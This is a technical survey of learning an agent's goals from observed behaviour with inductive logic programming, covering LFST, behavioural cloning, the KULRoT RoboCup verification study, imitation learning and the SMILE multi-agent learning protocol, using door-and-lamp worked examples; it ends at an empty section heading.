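# Learning an agent's goals from observed behaviour with inductive logic programming and learning from interpretation transitions

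## What it means to learn another agent's goal

Goal inference is the task of using an agent's observed actions, or the situations they lead to, to work out what the agent is trying to bring about. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s under the names plan recognition, intention recognition and goal recognition. Lorthioir, Inoue and Bourgne (2021) mention two typical uses in *Inferring Agents' Goals from Observing Successful Traces*: a free-flying robot on the International Space Station that tries to help an astronaut with a task, and a computer opponent in a strategy game that adapts to what the human player is doing.

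Some methods for this task state the inferred goal as a logical formula, such as "the door is closed and the lamp is on". The formula is either true or false in any given situation, and a person can read it, test it and object to it. These methods often guarantee that the formula they return agrees with the observations. However, a formula can agree with everything an agent has done and still not be the agent's goal, so whether an observer can treat it as the goal depends largely on further assumptions.

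### Goal, action model, decision model

A small example world has three variables: a door (open or closed), a lamp (on or off) and the agent's location (inside or outside the room). Each action changes one variable. An observer records two episodes, both starting with the door open and the lamp off. In the first, the agent starts inside, closes the door, switches on the lamp and stops. In the second, it starts outside, switches on the lamp, closes the door and stops. The agent wants the door closed and the lamp on, and does not care where it is, but the observer does not know this.

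An agent's *goal* is what it wants, which here is a condition on the state of the world. The observer could also use the same recordings to learn how the world responds to actions or how the agent chooses its actions, but these are separate problems.

An *action model* is a set of rules for which state an action leads to. Planning researchers commonly write it in the style of STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971, in which each action has preconditions (what must hold beforehand), add effects (what it makes true) and delete effects (what it makes false). Switching on the lamp has the precondition "lamp off", adds "lamp on" and deletes "lamp off". *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) still uses this style. The rules don't depend on who performs the action or why, and an observer can learn them even from an agent that has no goals. *Differentiable Learning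 of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) uses triplets of a state, an action and the state that follows. The triplets need not come from one continuous run, and an arbitrary random policy may have produced them. The learned model counts as equivalent to the true one if it generates the same successor states.

A *decision model* is a set of rules for which action the agent takes in a given state. For the two episodes, four rules are enough:

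- inside, door open, lamp off: close the door;
- inside, door closed, lamp off: switch on the lamp;
- outside, door open, lamp off: switch on the lamp;
- outside, door open, lamp on: close the door.

These rules reproduce all four recorded actions without mentioning a goal, but they give no prediction for a state the observer never saw. If the agent is inside with the door open and the lamp already on, no rule applies, whereas someone who knew the goal and the action model would expect the agent to close the door.

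Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, keep the pieces apart in a probabilistic model of how people infer goals. The agent has a goal *g*. Its plan depends on *g*, on the current state and on its previous plan, its action depends on the plan and the state, and the next state depends only on the previous state and the action. The goal does not appear in that last step, which is the action model. For the choice of action they use the rule

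P(a | s) = exp(−β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β·Q(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated cost of the shortest path to the goal that begins with action *a*, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available. With β at zero the agent acts at random; as β grows, it almost always takes the cheapest route.

One of their examples shows how much an observer can infer from such a rule. A person spelling a word by stacking lettered blocks has put *i* on top of *n* and *k*, so "pink" looks likely. Then the person puts *t* on top of *p*. All the letters for "pink" are still there, and the word still completes "ink" as well as before. It becomes implausible only if the observer assumes that the person is reasonably efficient, because burying the *p* would be a poor way to spell "pink". The observer has learned something about the goal by assuming part of the decision model.

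### Choosing from a list, or learning the list

In most work on goal recognition, the observer starts with a list of candidate goals. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, give their method an action model, a starting state and a set of possible goals. The method keeps each goal for which some optimal (cheapest) plan contains the observed actions in the observed order. In their illustration, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The two observed moves lie on a shortest route to I and on a shortest route to K, but not on any shortest route to C, so the method rules out C. Requiring optimal plans in effect adds a decision model, that of a perfectly rational agent.

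The standard definition still includes a list of candidate goals. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) adopts Ramírez and Geffner's formulation: take a planning task, replace its single goal with a set of hypotheses, and add a sequence of observations. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) define the problem with a finite set of candidates that contains the true goal. Their test problems have an average of 2 candidates in the simplest domain and about 20 in a block-stacking domain. They count an answer as correct when the true goal is among those the recogniser ranks highest, so a recogniser cannot correctly identify a goal that is not on the list.

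Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise object that most computational models of human goal inference assume a small, fixed set of goals, and so do not explain how people think of plausible goals in the first place. In their experiment, the hidden word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which gave 145 to 807 possible words depending on the scenario. Their model proposes only words that would complete what the agent has already stacked, rather than going through the whole list, and then discards those that make the agent's moves look irrational. This loosens the usual assumption, though the possible goals are still limited to words in a dictionary.

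Lorthioir, Bourgne and Inoue (2018), in *Identifying Goals of Agents by Learning from Observations*, set out to learn the list of candidate goals itself. They treat the goal as a concept, much as one might learn the concept "chair" from examples of chairs and non-chairs, and infer it from a series of successful attempts. Their algorithm, LFST (Learning From Successful Traces), does not assign probabilities to the goals it returns. In the 2021 paper, Lorthioir and colleagues suggest that it could serve as a first stage for ordinary goal recognition, producing the candidates that a method like Ramírez and Geffner's needs.

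LFST needs more data than the recogniser that Gusmão and colleagues describe. Their recogniser takes an ordered sequence of actions from one plan, possibly with gaps and without any information about the state of the world, and can offer a guess on very little evidence. LFST needs full states, several episodes, and a clear sign of when the agent has achieved its goal, but its basic version needs neither an action model nor an account of how the agent plans.

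### States, traces and terms

An *atom* is a statement that a variable has a given value, such as "lamp is on". A *state* describes the world at one moment with one atom for each variable, so the door-and-lamp world has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions.

Lorthioir and colleagues mark success with a special action that changes nothing and that the agent performs as soon as it reaches a goal. A *successful trace* is one that finishes with this action, so it ends in the first state where the agent has reached a goal. In *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, by contrast, a trace is a series of images and actions followed by a complete description of the final state. Nothing marks that state as one the agent wanted, and learning an action model doesn't require such a mark.

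With each state in the order door, lamp, place, the two episodes are these:

- Trace 1: (open, off, in), (closed, off, in), (closed, on, in), stop.
- Trace 2: (open, off, out), (open, on, out), (closed, on, out), stop.

We can classify the six states from where the agent stops. A *positive example* is a state known to satisfy the goal, and a *negative example* is one known not to. The last state of each trace is positive. Every earlier state is negative, because the agent stops at the first goal state it reaches.

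| State | Door | Lamp | Place | Position | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | open | off | in | trace 1, start | negative |
| s2 | closed | off | in | trace 1, middle | negative |
| s3 | closed | on | in | trace 1, end | positive |
| s4 | open | off | out | trace 2, start | negative |
| s5 | open | on | out | trace 2, middle | negative |
| s6 | closed | on | out | trace 2, end | positive |

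The labels are correct only if the agent stops when it reaches its goal and the goal depends on the current state alone, not on how the agent got there. Lorthioir and colleagues admit that these are strong assumptions. Agents usually carry on after reaching a goal, and an observer would then have to identify the moment of success by looking for a marked change in behaviour.

A *term* is a conjunction of atoms (atoms joined by "and"), called a prototype in the LFST papers. A term *covers* a state when all its atoms hold in that state. "Closed and on" covers s3 and s6, while "closed" alone also covers s2. Dropping an atom from a term never removes any of the states it covers and may add more, so the shorter term is more general. An agent may have several goals and be content with any of them, so the hypothesis takes *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), which is one or more terms joined by "or".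 Each term is a possible goal, and a DNF covers a state when at least one of its terms does. A DNF is a *consistent hypothesis* when it covers every positive example and no negative example seen so far. "Closed and on" is consistent, but "on" alone is not, because it covers the negative example s5.

Ramírez and Geffner's goals are close to single terms. Their 2009 definition allows any set of fluents (facts that can hold or fail to hold in a planning problem) to be a goal, so a goal can leave most of the world unspecified. Lorthioir and colleagues say the earlier method takes a goal to be an entire final state, but the definition does not require that.

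### The inductive logic programming task

Finding a formula that separates positive from negative examples is an old problem in machine learning. Its most general logical form belongs to *inductive logic programming* (ILP), where a learner finds logical rules that, together with background knowledge, account for examples. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) defines the standard task with three inputs: the *background knowledge* B, which is the facts and rules the learner starts with, the positive examples E⁺, and the negative examples E⁻. The output is a *hypothesis* H, a set of rules that together with B entails every example in E⁺ and none in E⁻. A set of rules and facts *entails* a statement when the statement is true in every situation where all those rules and facts are true.

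Their introductory case has four people. Alice and Bob are lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy lego; all of this is background knowledge. Alice is happy (the positive example) and the other three are not. The rule "lego builders are happy" fails because it entails that Bob is happy. "Estate agents who enjoy lego are happy" fails for another reason, which is that it does not entail that Alice is. The rule that works, in the notation of logic programs, is

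`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

The head, on the left, is true whenever all the conditions on the right are true. The comma means "and", and the capital letter stands for any individual.

ILP adds that last feature to a plain table of attributes. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Relational Learning*, gives an example closer to learning an agent's goals, in which a program must learn what Joe likes. The data record that Joe likes resort 14 and dislikes resort 35. A learner that can only handle features of Joe cannot generalise from this, because "resort 14" is a meaningless name. An ILP learner can follow the relations from the resort to the beach near it and from the beach to its sand, and learn the rule that Joe likes resorts near sandy beaches, which also applies to resorts he has never visited.

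The two literatures use some words differently. Cropper and Dumančić call a hypothesis complete if it entails all the positive examples, and consistent if it entails no negative ones. The LFST papers call a hypothesis consistent only if it meets both requirements, and we do the same here. Two other words have meanings in logic programming that are unrelated to what an agent wants: a "term" is a name, a variable or a compound built from them, and a "goal" is a rule without a head.

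The door-and-lamp problem fits the ILP mould easily. The background knowledge lists the atoms of each state: `door(s3, closed)`, `lamp(s3, on)`, `place(s3, in)`, and so on for all six. The positive examples are `achieved(s3)` and `achieved(s6)`, and the negative ones are `achieved(s1)`, `achieved(s2)`, `achieved(s4)` and `achieved(s5)`. The hidden goal becomes the rule

`achieved(S) :- door(S, closed), lamp(S, on).`

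With the background facts, this rule entails both positive examples and none of the negative ones.

The learner can find the rule only because somebody chose to record the lamp. Without that variable, s2 and s3 would both be described as "closed, in". Since s2 is a negative example and s3 a positive one, no formula over door and place could cover s3 and exclude s2. Cropper and Dumančić note more generally that too little background knowledge may exclude a good hypothesis from the search, while too much irrelevant knowledge makes the search harder. An observer who learns the list of goals therefore still relies on prior assumptions, because the choice of variables partly determines which goals can be learned, as a list given in advance would.

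Even with the right variables, the six labels do not determine the goal. A DNF over the three variables can pick out any set of the eight states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible goals. The agent was never in two of the states, (open, on, in) and (closed, off, out), so these have no labels, and four of the 256 goals fit the other six. One of the four is "closed and on". Another also counts both unseen states as successes, and can be written as "on and in, or closed and out". This formula fits the labels equally well, because its first term covers s3, its second covers s6, and neither covers a negative example. The textbook's version of the ILP task looks for a simplest hypothesis, so it would favour "closed and on". That is the correct goal here, but the preference for simplicity is built into the learner. The agent's behaviour in these two traces does not support one formula over the other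 unless the observer also assumes something about how the agent chooses its actions.

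## Rules learned from experts and observed agents, up to 2009

Much of the early work that applied logical learning to recorded behaviour aimed to learn the decision model. The goal was either absent from the learned rules or supplied by a person.

### Behavioural cloning

In behavioural cloning, researchers log the situations a skilled human operator faces while controlling a complex system, and the actions the operator takes. A person chooses which variables to log. An induction program, which generalises from examples, then uses the log to learn a control strategy, which maps situations to actions. Bain and Sammut (2001) report that the first studies produced working controllers this way, but that these "clones" were brittle and hard to understand.

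The four decision rules for the door-and-lamp world form a small clone that breaks easily. Suppose there is a switch on each side of the wall and the outer one stops working. When the agent is outside with the door open and the lamp off, the rule is to switch on the lamp. Pressing the switch changes nothing, so the same rule keeps applying and the clone presses indefinitely. An agent with the goal "closed and on" and an action model updated for the broken switch would walk inside and use the other switch. The clone's rules don't include the goal, so they give no basis for this detour.

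As a remedy, Bain and Sammut describe separating an agent's goals from its knowledge of how to achieve them. One way to obtain the goals is to ask the expert.

### Goals that the expert labels

Van Lent and Laird, in *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain*, describe Observo-Soar, a system that learned task knowledge by watching an expert. They considered it an advantage that the expert only had to demonstrate the task. In Könik and Laird's *Learning Goal Hierarchies from Structured Observations and Expert Annotations* (2006), the expert also notes which goal he or she was pursuing at each point in the recorded behaviour. The learner uses background knowledge to interpret the behaviour and the notes, splits the problem into separate tasks of learning a concept from positive and negative examples, and returns a hierarchy of goals as first-order rules (rules whose variables can stand for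 any object).

Könik and Laird (2002) describe an early version of the design in *Hierarchical Procedural Knowledge Learning Through Observation using Inductive Logic Programming*. The domain is Quake, a first-person computer game in which the player moves through a map of rooms and doors, collects items and meets enemies. An earlier system, KnoMic, used a plain table of attributes. Könik and Laird expected such a learner to have trouble when there are several enemies of the same kind or when the right move depends on the layout of the map.

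They divide the expert's skill into *operators*, each encoding how to do one sub-task. Operators take parameters and can be nested. For example, to carry out `get_item(item1)` when the item is in another room, the agent may select the sub-operator `goto_door(d)` for some door *d*. The expert plays through an interface that records a symbolic trace, including the current room and its place in the map. The expert then labels intervals of the trace with the names and parameters of the operators in use. They choose rooms, doors and items from a drawn map so that the labels match the program's names for them.

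The annotated trace yields examples for several concepts per operator, including the *goal condition*, which determines when the agent ends the operator, and the *precondition*, which determines when the agent starts it. For the goal condition, positive examples come from the points where the expert ended the operator, and negative examples come from the periods when the expert continued it. For the precondition, positive examples are states just before the expert selected the operator, and negative examples are states where the expert preferred a different one. Only states in which the same higher-level operator was active are used, so rules for choosing a door don't have to account for why the expert wanted the item.

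For `goto_door`, the ILP system Progol found a rule with six conditions. The first, `active_get_item`, holds when the agent is trying to get a particular item. The other five identify the agent's current room, a shortest path from it, the room where that path ends, and a door on the path, and check that the item is in the final room. When all six hold, the agent should go to that door. The background knowledge supplied the map facts and the definition of a shortest path. The rule works for any item and any room. No sensor recorded what the expert was trying to do, so the information for the first condition came from the annotations.

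The evidence behind the rule is thin. Könik and Laird generated the examples at random in a simplified model of Quake and had not yet begun experiments with traces from real experts. The test therefore shows that an ILP system can express and find a sensible rule with their encoding, but it does not measure how well the method works on a person's play.

The goal condition uses nearly the same labels as the six states of the door-and-lamp world. In both, carrying on means "not yet" and stopping means "achieved", but here the expert also says which goal has just ended. The learner can find a formula for when a named goal counts as achieved, but it relies on the expert to identify the goal. If the expert later explains a wrong turning as a deliberate search for armour, the learned rules will reflect that explanation.

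### Specifications from a football team's behaviour

Könik and Laird wanted to reproduce an expert's decisions, whereas a group at the university in Leuven used ILP in the late 1990s to check whether programs behaved as their designers intended. In *Using ILP-systems for verification and validation of multi-agent systems*, Jacobs, Driessens and De Raedt (1998) proposed learning a partial specification from a program's behaviour, in the form of readable rules that describe what the program does. The designers could then compare these rules with their intentions and correct the program.

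Driessens, Jacobs and colleagues (1999) describe one such check in full in *Inductive Verification and Validation of the KULRoT RoboCup Team*. RoboCup's simulator league is a football competition between teams of programs, and KULRoT was the Leuven team. The researchers note that nobody can formally define a player's goal beyond "play good football". They had each player log its latest action and its own picture of the field at regular intervals. The logs of all eleven players from one ten-minute game gave about 17,000 state descriptions. The logs also contained the players' beliefs and an internal counter, which an opponent watching the game could not have seen.

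The researchers supplied background knowledge that translated raw commands into football terms. A player looking for the ball always turned by 85 degrees, so they renamed that command "search for the ball". A move to a point within five units of the ball became "move to the ball". They then used Tilde, an ILP system that learns decision trees with logical tests, to predict a player's action from its picture of the field. They left out cases in which the player did nothing, attributing the inaction to processing delays.

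The counter, which they called the bucket, decreased every cycle, and when it reached zero the player returned to its home position. The table gives the tree's predictions for this version of the team and a later one, with the number correct for each.

| Situation | Predicted action | First version | After redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball not in sight | search for the ball | 7,770 of 7,771 | 7,180 of 7,318 |
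| Ball in own area, player has it, near the opponents' goal | shoot | 15 of 15 | 48 of 48 |
| Ball in own area, player has it, elsewhere | pass | 122 of 124 | 85 of 85 |
| Ball in own area, player does not have it | move to the ball | 1,007 of 1,015 | 796 of 810 |
| Ball outside own area, player due to return home | move back | 342 of 347 | 384 of 394 |
| Ball outside own area, player not due to return | watch the ball | 2,541 of 3,460 | 3,826 of 3,840 |

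Nearly all of the first tree is accurate, but its prediction for watching the ball is right only 73.4% of the time. To find out what the players were doing in the remaining cases, the researchers used Claudien, which looks for regularities in examples without class labels. It found two rules. One is that when a player can see the ball, the ball is outside the player's area and the bucket is not empty, the player moves back to its home position if it does anything.

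This rule held in 26% of the cases. Players were going home when they were designed to watch the ball. The researchers traced the fault to the bucket. A player involved in the game did not respond at once when the bucket ran empty, so it went home later, at the wrong moment. They replaced the bucket with a simpler behaviour in which a player returns when it notices that it is too far from home. Accuracy for watching the ball rose to 99.6%. Driessens and colleagues report that the team also performed better, but they give no match results.

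They also checked whether team-mates agreed about where everyone was. One rule, with an accuracy of 78%, was that when two players are less than 10 units apart, their beliefs about the position of one of them differ by less than 2 units. The real positions were unknown, so they could only compare the players' beliefs with each other.

The rule about players moving back shows a difficulty for goal inference. It correctly describes a pattern in their behaviour, but that pattern was a programming fault. An outsider who assumed that the players were doing what they meant to do could have concluded that they sometimes prefer being at home to watching the ball. The researchers could call it a fault only because they already knew what the players were supposed to do.

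### Agents that revise their own plans

In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, an agent learns about its own plans, and its goals are known from the start. The agent has beliefs about the world, desires (states of affairs it wants to bring about) and intentions (plans it has committed to). Its designer gives it a library of plans, each with a *context*, the condition under which the agent may adopt the plan. If the context is too broad, the agent will adopt the plan in situations where it fails. Guerra-Hernández, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Soldano studied BDI agents that correct these contexts using the record of their own successes and failures.

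The broken outside switch shows how this can work. Suppose an agent that desires "lamp on" has the plan "press the nearest switch", with the context "lamp off". It tries the plan in all four states where the lamp is off. The plan succeeds in the two states where the agent is inside and fails in the two where it is outside. If successes are positive examples and failures are negative ones, the hypothesis "lamp off" is inconsistent because it covers both failures. "Lamp off and agent inside" is consistent, and becomes the new context. For each attempt, the agent observes the outcome and its own beliefs when it adopted the plan. It is given the desire, the plan and the test for success. It learns the conditions under which the plan works, and its desire does not change.

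*Learning in multi-agent systems* (Alonso, d'Inverno and colleagues, 2001) describes a general form of this procedure. Each agent collects examples from the actions and plans it has carried out and their outcomes. An ILP system combines these examples with domain knowledge to learn a definition of a target concept chosen by the system's designer, such as success. The agent then uses that definition in planning. Most ILP methods work on a whole batch of examples at once, so the agent also has to decide which experiences to keep and when to learn again. Alonso and colleagues suggest learning again once the current hypothesis has made more than a certain number of mistakes.

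An agent that never leaves the room will never see the plan fail, so it will keep the faulty context. Another agent with the same plan may have had the missing experience. Combining what they know is difficult because, as Alonso and colleagues point out, researchers developed the existing algorithms for single agents with separate hypotheses, and these algorithms need extensive changes before many agents can arrive at a joint hypothesis. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Soldano later worked on this problem with Gauvain Bourgne in SMILE, a protocol by which a group keeps a shared hypothesis consistent with all its members' examples.

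### Imitation, one example at a time

Bombini, Di Mauro and colleagues (2009), in *Relational Learning by Imitation*, return to an agent that watches another. Their learner sees a demonstrator's situation and action, and tries to predict the action from the rules it has so far. They assume the demonstrator acts well in pursuit of a given goal. The learner outputs a policy, a decision model in the form of logical rules.

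The rules come from INTHELEX, an incremental ILP system that stores every example and revises its theory only when a new example contradicts it. If the theory fails to cover a positive example, the system drops conditions from a rule, adds a new rule or records an exception. If the theory covers a negative example, the system adds a condition, possibly negated, or records an exception.

The test domain is a 4 × 4 grid surrounded by a wall. A predator follows a fixed strategy for catching a prey that moves at random, and each perceives only its own square and the four next to it. In one learned rule, a predator with a wall to the north and the prey to the south moves north. This is a way of waiting, because an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is, and the predator makes a catch if the prey steps onto its square. The rule includes neither the goal nor the action model, and to a reader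 who doesn't know them the move looks like a mistake.

Bombini and colleagues then added background rules for the order of the compass directions, such as that east follows north. The learner could now express "the opposite side" using relations between directions. One new rule was to move towards a wall when the prey is on the other side, whichever way the pair is facing, so it covers four situations. Across the same ten sequences of observations, the average policy shrank from 9.4 rules to 6.4.

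The demonstrator supplies only positive examples, so the learner generates the negative ones. It labels each action that the demonstrator could have taken but didn't as negative in that state, and removes the label only if the demonstrator later takes that action in the same state. On average, a sequence had 322.5 positive examples and 967.5 negative ones, or three negatives for every positive.

That assumption is risky when several actions are equally good. In the second door-and-lamp episode, the agent stood outside with the door open and the lamp off, and switched on the lamp first. Closing the door first would have served its goal just as well, but this method would label it a mistake. If the agent always acts in the same order, no later observation will correct the label. This matters little if the learner only has to imitate the agent, but a learner that uses the rules to infer what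 the agent wants will mistake a habit for a preference. The preconditions in Könik and Laird's system carry a similar risk, since their negative examples are also states in which the expert merely chose something else.

In a companion paper, *A Logic Programming Framework for Learning by Imitation* (2009), the same researchers apply the method to stacking blocks. The demonstrator puts all the blocks in one stack, puts them all on the floor, or puts one particular block on another. The system learned policies averaging 5.2 rules from an average of about 2,440 positive and negative examples per sequence, and about 820 examples were enough for a good policy. Under one rule, the system moves a block to the floor when that block is on another that is off the floor, a block D is on the floor, and the goal is to have D on a block E. The learner received this goal, which appears in the rule as the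 condition `goal_on(D, E)`, as part of its input.

Bombini and colleagues cite a 2006 model by Jansen and Belpaeme that infers the intended goal of a demonstration through repeated interaction, without copying the steps. They object that this model and the other imitation methods they review lack a relational language in which to generalise. Relational inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a demonstrator is rewarded for, later used such a language to infer goals.

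## Agents that learn one hypothesis together: SMILE, 2007 to 2014

Two observers who watch the same agent on different days see different episodes, and perhaps neither sees enough to identify its goal. In the door-and-lamp world, someone who saw only the first trace could not tell that the agent's location is irrelevant. Bourgne, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Soldano (2007) introduced SMILE (Sound Multi-agent Incremental LEarning), a protocol for combining such partial experience in one shared hypothesis.

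SMILE grew out of work on the BDI agents that correct the contexts of their plans, but its protocol applies to any concept for which agents can collect positive and negative examples, such as the set of states in which a plan works or in which another agent has reached its goal. The protocol has no features specific to observing other agents.

In SMILE, agents send each other hypotheses, and they send an example only when it contradicts a hypothesis they have received. Sending every example to a single learner would be simpler, but *Towards refinement of abductive or inductive hypotheses through propagation* mentions practical obstacles and privacy as reasons why this is often impossible.

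### The protocol

Every agent has its own memory of examples and a copy of the current shared hypothesis. A revision goes as follows.

1. An agent receives an example that contradicts the shared hypothesis. It acts as the *learner* for this revision, and all the others act as *critics*.
2. The learner revises the hypothesis until it agrees with every example in the learner's own memory.
3. The learner sends the result to one critic.
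4. The critic checks it against its own memory. It either accepts the hypothesis or sends back one example that contradicts it.
5. After an objection, the learner stores the new example and returns to step 2, and every critic has to judge the new version. After an acceptance, the learner moves on to the next critic.
6. Once all the critics have accepted the same version, the learner tells them so and they all adopt it.

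The roles last for one revision only. Whichever agent meets the next contradicting example becomes the next learner.

### The theorem and its conditions

Cons(B, K) means that a set of beliefs B agrees with a set of observations K. In concept learning, the only belief is the hypothesis H, and Cons(H, K) means that H is consistent with the examples in K. An agent *i* with beliefs Bᵢ and memory Kᵢ is *a-consistent* when Cons(Bᵢ, Kᵢ) holds. It is *mas-consistent* (from "multi-agent system") when Cons(Bᵢ, K) holds, where K = K₁ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ is the combined memory of all n agents.

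The theorem is that every completed revision leaves all the agents mas-consistent. *Learning better together* (Bourgne, Soldano and El Fallah Seghrouchni, 2010) restates it from the 2007 paper. The theorem assumes that the learner's revision method always restores agreement with the learner's own memory, and that consistency is *additive*, meaning that if B agrees with K₁ and with K₂, then B agrees with K₁ ∪ K₂.

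Additivity does its main work when the last critic accepts. By then each agent has compared H with its own memory, but nobody has compared it with K as a whole. Additivity makes the separate checks sufficient:

Cons(H, K₁) and … and Cons(H, Kₙ) ⇒ Cons(H, K₁ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ).

Additivity also explains why a critic can object with a single example. If H were consistent with each of the critic's examples separately, additivity would make it consistent with all of them together. So if H conflicts with the critic's memory, at least one example in that memory must contradict H by itself.

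The process is also guaranteed to stop. Rodrigues, Soldano and colleagues (2014), in *A Consistency Based Approach of Action Model Learning in a Community*, state additivity as an "if and only if", so a hypothesis that agrees with a set of examples also agrees with every subset of it. Because the learner's proposal agrees with everything in the learner's memory, a critic's counterexample is always new to the learner. The learner adds each counterexample to its memory, and since the group holds finitely many examples, the counterexamples eventually run out.

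Looser standards of consistency can fail to meet the condition. For example, if a hypothesis counted as consistent when it made at most one mistake, two agents could each find one mistake and accept the hypothesis, even though it makes two on their combined examples.

Agents may have private beliefs alongside the shared hypothesis. Bourgne and colleagues then require the two parts to be independent, meaning that an agent's beliefs agree with its observations exactly when the shared part and the private part each agree with them. Without this requirement, an agent could adopt a hypothesis that every critic had accepted, then find that the hypothesis combined with one of its private beliefs conflicts with an observation. Agents that learn only a concept have no private beliefs, so they meet the requirement automatically.

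The "slow learning" assumption is that the group finishes each revision before the next example arrives. Without it, a critic could accept H and then receive an example that contradicts it, and the learner could still collect the remaining acceptances and announce H even though it no longer fits the group's data.

Goal inference adds the assumption that all the observers are watching for the same goal. If a third observer watches a different agent that wants only the lamp on, and sees it stop in the state (open, on, out), that state is a positive example for this observer, but the second trace makes it a negative one (s5). No formula can both cover and exclude the same state, so no revision can succeed.

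### How the learner revises a DNF

*Apprentissage Multi Agent à Mémoire Bornée* (Bourgne, Soldano and El Fallah Seghrouchni, 2012) describes how SMILE revises formulas in DNF, which the theorem does not specify. The method uses the *least general generalisation* (lgg) of a term and an example, which is the most specific term that covers both the example and everything the original term covered. For terms made of atoms, the learner computes the lgg by keeping only the atoms that the term and the example share. For example, the lgg of "closed, on, in" and the state (closed, on, out) is "closed, on".

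When H does not cover a new positive example, the learner goes through the terms of H in turn and computes the lgg of each with the example. It stops at the first lgg that covers no negative example in its memory and replaces the term with that lgg. If every lgg covers a negative example, the learner adds the new example's full description to H as a separate term.

When H covers a negative example, the learner replaces each term that covers it with one or more new terms, each the lgg of some of the positive examples. Together, the new terms must cover the positive examples that the rest of H leaves uncovered, and must not cover any negative example.

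In both cases, the learner then drops any term that is less general than another. The method tends to change H as little as possible and keep the number of terms small.

### The door and the lamp with two observers

Observer A receives the first trace (s1, s2, s3) and observer B receives the second (s4, s5, s6). The hypothesis starts empty and covers nothing, so the negative examples s1 and s2 require no revision. When A receives the positive example s3, there are no terms to generalise, so A adds the full description "closed, on, in". B has no examples yet, so it accepts the revision.

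B then receives two negative examples, s4 and s5, which the hypothesis does not cover. The positive example s6 (closed, on, out) contradicts the hypothesis, so B computes the lgg, "closed, on", and finds that it covers neither s4 nor s5. A checks the proposal against s1, s2 and s3 and accepts it. The group now holds the agent's actual goal. Alone, A would have kept "closed, on, in" and B would have ended with "closed, on, out".

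No surplus term remains here, and neither observer objects. The same holds for any single-term goal if the labels are correct. Every positive example then contains all the goal's atoms, so the atoms shared by any set of positive examples include them too. The learner's one term can be too specific, as A's first hypothesis was, but it never covers a negative example.

An agent with two goals makes more trouble. Suppose it is satisfied when the door is closed and the lamp is on, and also when the door is open and it is inside. The observers see four short episodes, in this order:

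| Episode | Observer | Start (negative) | End (positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | open, on, out | open, on, in |
| 2 | B | closed, off, in | closed, on, in |
| 3 | B | closed, off, out | closed, on, out |
| 4 | A | closed, off, in | open, off, in |

After the first episode the hypothesis is "open, on, in". After the second it is "on, in", which both observers accept. In the third, B meets the positive example (closed, on, out) and generalises to "on", since neither of the negative examples in B's memory has the lamp on. This time A objects:

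| B's proposal | A's reply |
|---|---|
| on | rejects it: (open, on, out) is negative |
| closed, on | rejects it: (open, on, in) is positive |
| closed, on; or open, on, in | accepts |

In the fourth episode, A generalises "open, on, in" to "open, in", and B accepts. The final hypothesis is "closed, on; or open, in", which is exactly the agent's two goals.

A lone observer who sees all four episodes in the same order gets a different result. At the third episode this observer already knows that (open, on, out) is negative, so it never tries "on". It keeps "on, in" and adds "closed, on, out" as a separate term. At the fourth it cannot generalise either term without covering a negative example, so it adds "open, off, in". It ends with three terms:

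"on, in; or closed, on, out; or open, off, in".

This formula covers exactly the same four states as the agent's real goals, so it describes exactly when the agent is satisfied. But it is wrong as a list of goals, because the agent has two goals and "lamp on and inside" is not one of them.

Having two observers doesn't reliably prevent this. If A sees the third episode and B the fourth, they arrive at the same three terms as the lone observer, and neither objects. Both formulas are mas-consistent, so the theorem allows either, and which one the group adopts depends on which observer saw which episode.

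### Why groups learned better than single agents

Bourgne and his co-authors did not expect a group of agents to predict better than a single agent that receives the same examples, because both have the same information and each maintains one hypothesis. But the group did predict better on some difficult Boolean functions. The 2010 paper investigates the cause using two of these functions. In the 11-bit multiplexer, three of the bits give the number of one of the other eight, and the example is positive if that bit is 1. This function has eight terms of four atoms each. In the xor problem, an example has 28 bits and is positive if an odd number of the first three are 1, and the other 25 are irrelevant.

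The researchers gave the learners 200 examples of the multiplexer problem and 100 of the xor problem, then measured accuracy on separate test examples. They compared a single agent and the full group with two variants, which helped separate the possible causes of any difference in accuracy.

In the *selection* variant, one agent learns from all the examples but the last. A second agent then starts with only the last example, and the first acts as its critic, so the second learns almost entirely from examples that contradicted one of its proposals. In the *search* variant, each example goes to a new agent, which revises the hypothesis it inherits and has to satisfy all its predecessors, so the group works through many more hypotheses.

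| Problem | Single agent | Selection variant | Search variant | Full group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-bit multiplexer | 0.874 | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Xor, 25 irrelevant bits | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.919 | 0.952 |

On the multiplexer, the second agent in the selection variant received about 70 counterexamples and learned a better hypothesis from them than the single agent did from all 200 examples. The search variant added a larger gain on both problems. Bourgne and colleagues conclude that wider search accounts for most of the improvement. The method always discards terms that are less general than others, so it favours simple hypotheses, and a longer search is more likely to find one. The four episodes above are a small example of this. B's overgeneralisation to "on" forced the group to rebuild its hypothesis, and the rebuilt version was simpler than the lone observer's.

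These results are close to a best case, because the researchers chose the numbers of examples at which the group's advantage was greatest. The xor results also varied widely between trials, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.14. On real data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection used to test learning programs, groups did better in only a few cases. Many of those data sets are noisy, and searching harder for a formula that fits every example does not help when some of the examples are wrong.

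The advantage also appears to come from extra search rather than from cooperation. A single agent that reconsidered its hypothesis as often might gain as much, but the comparison does not test this because the single agent had no chance to do so.

### Broadcasting, forgetting and limited memory

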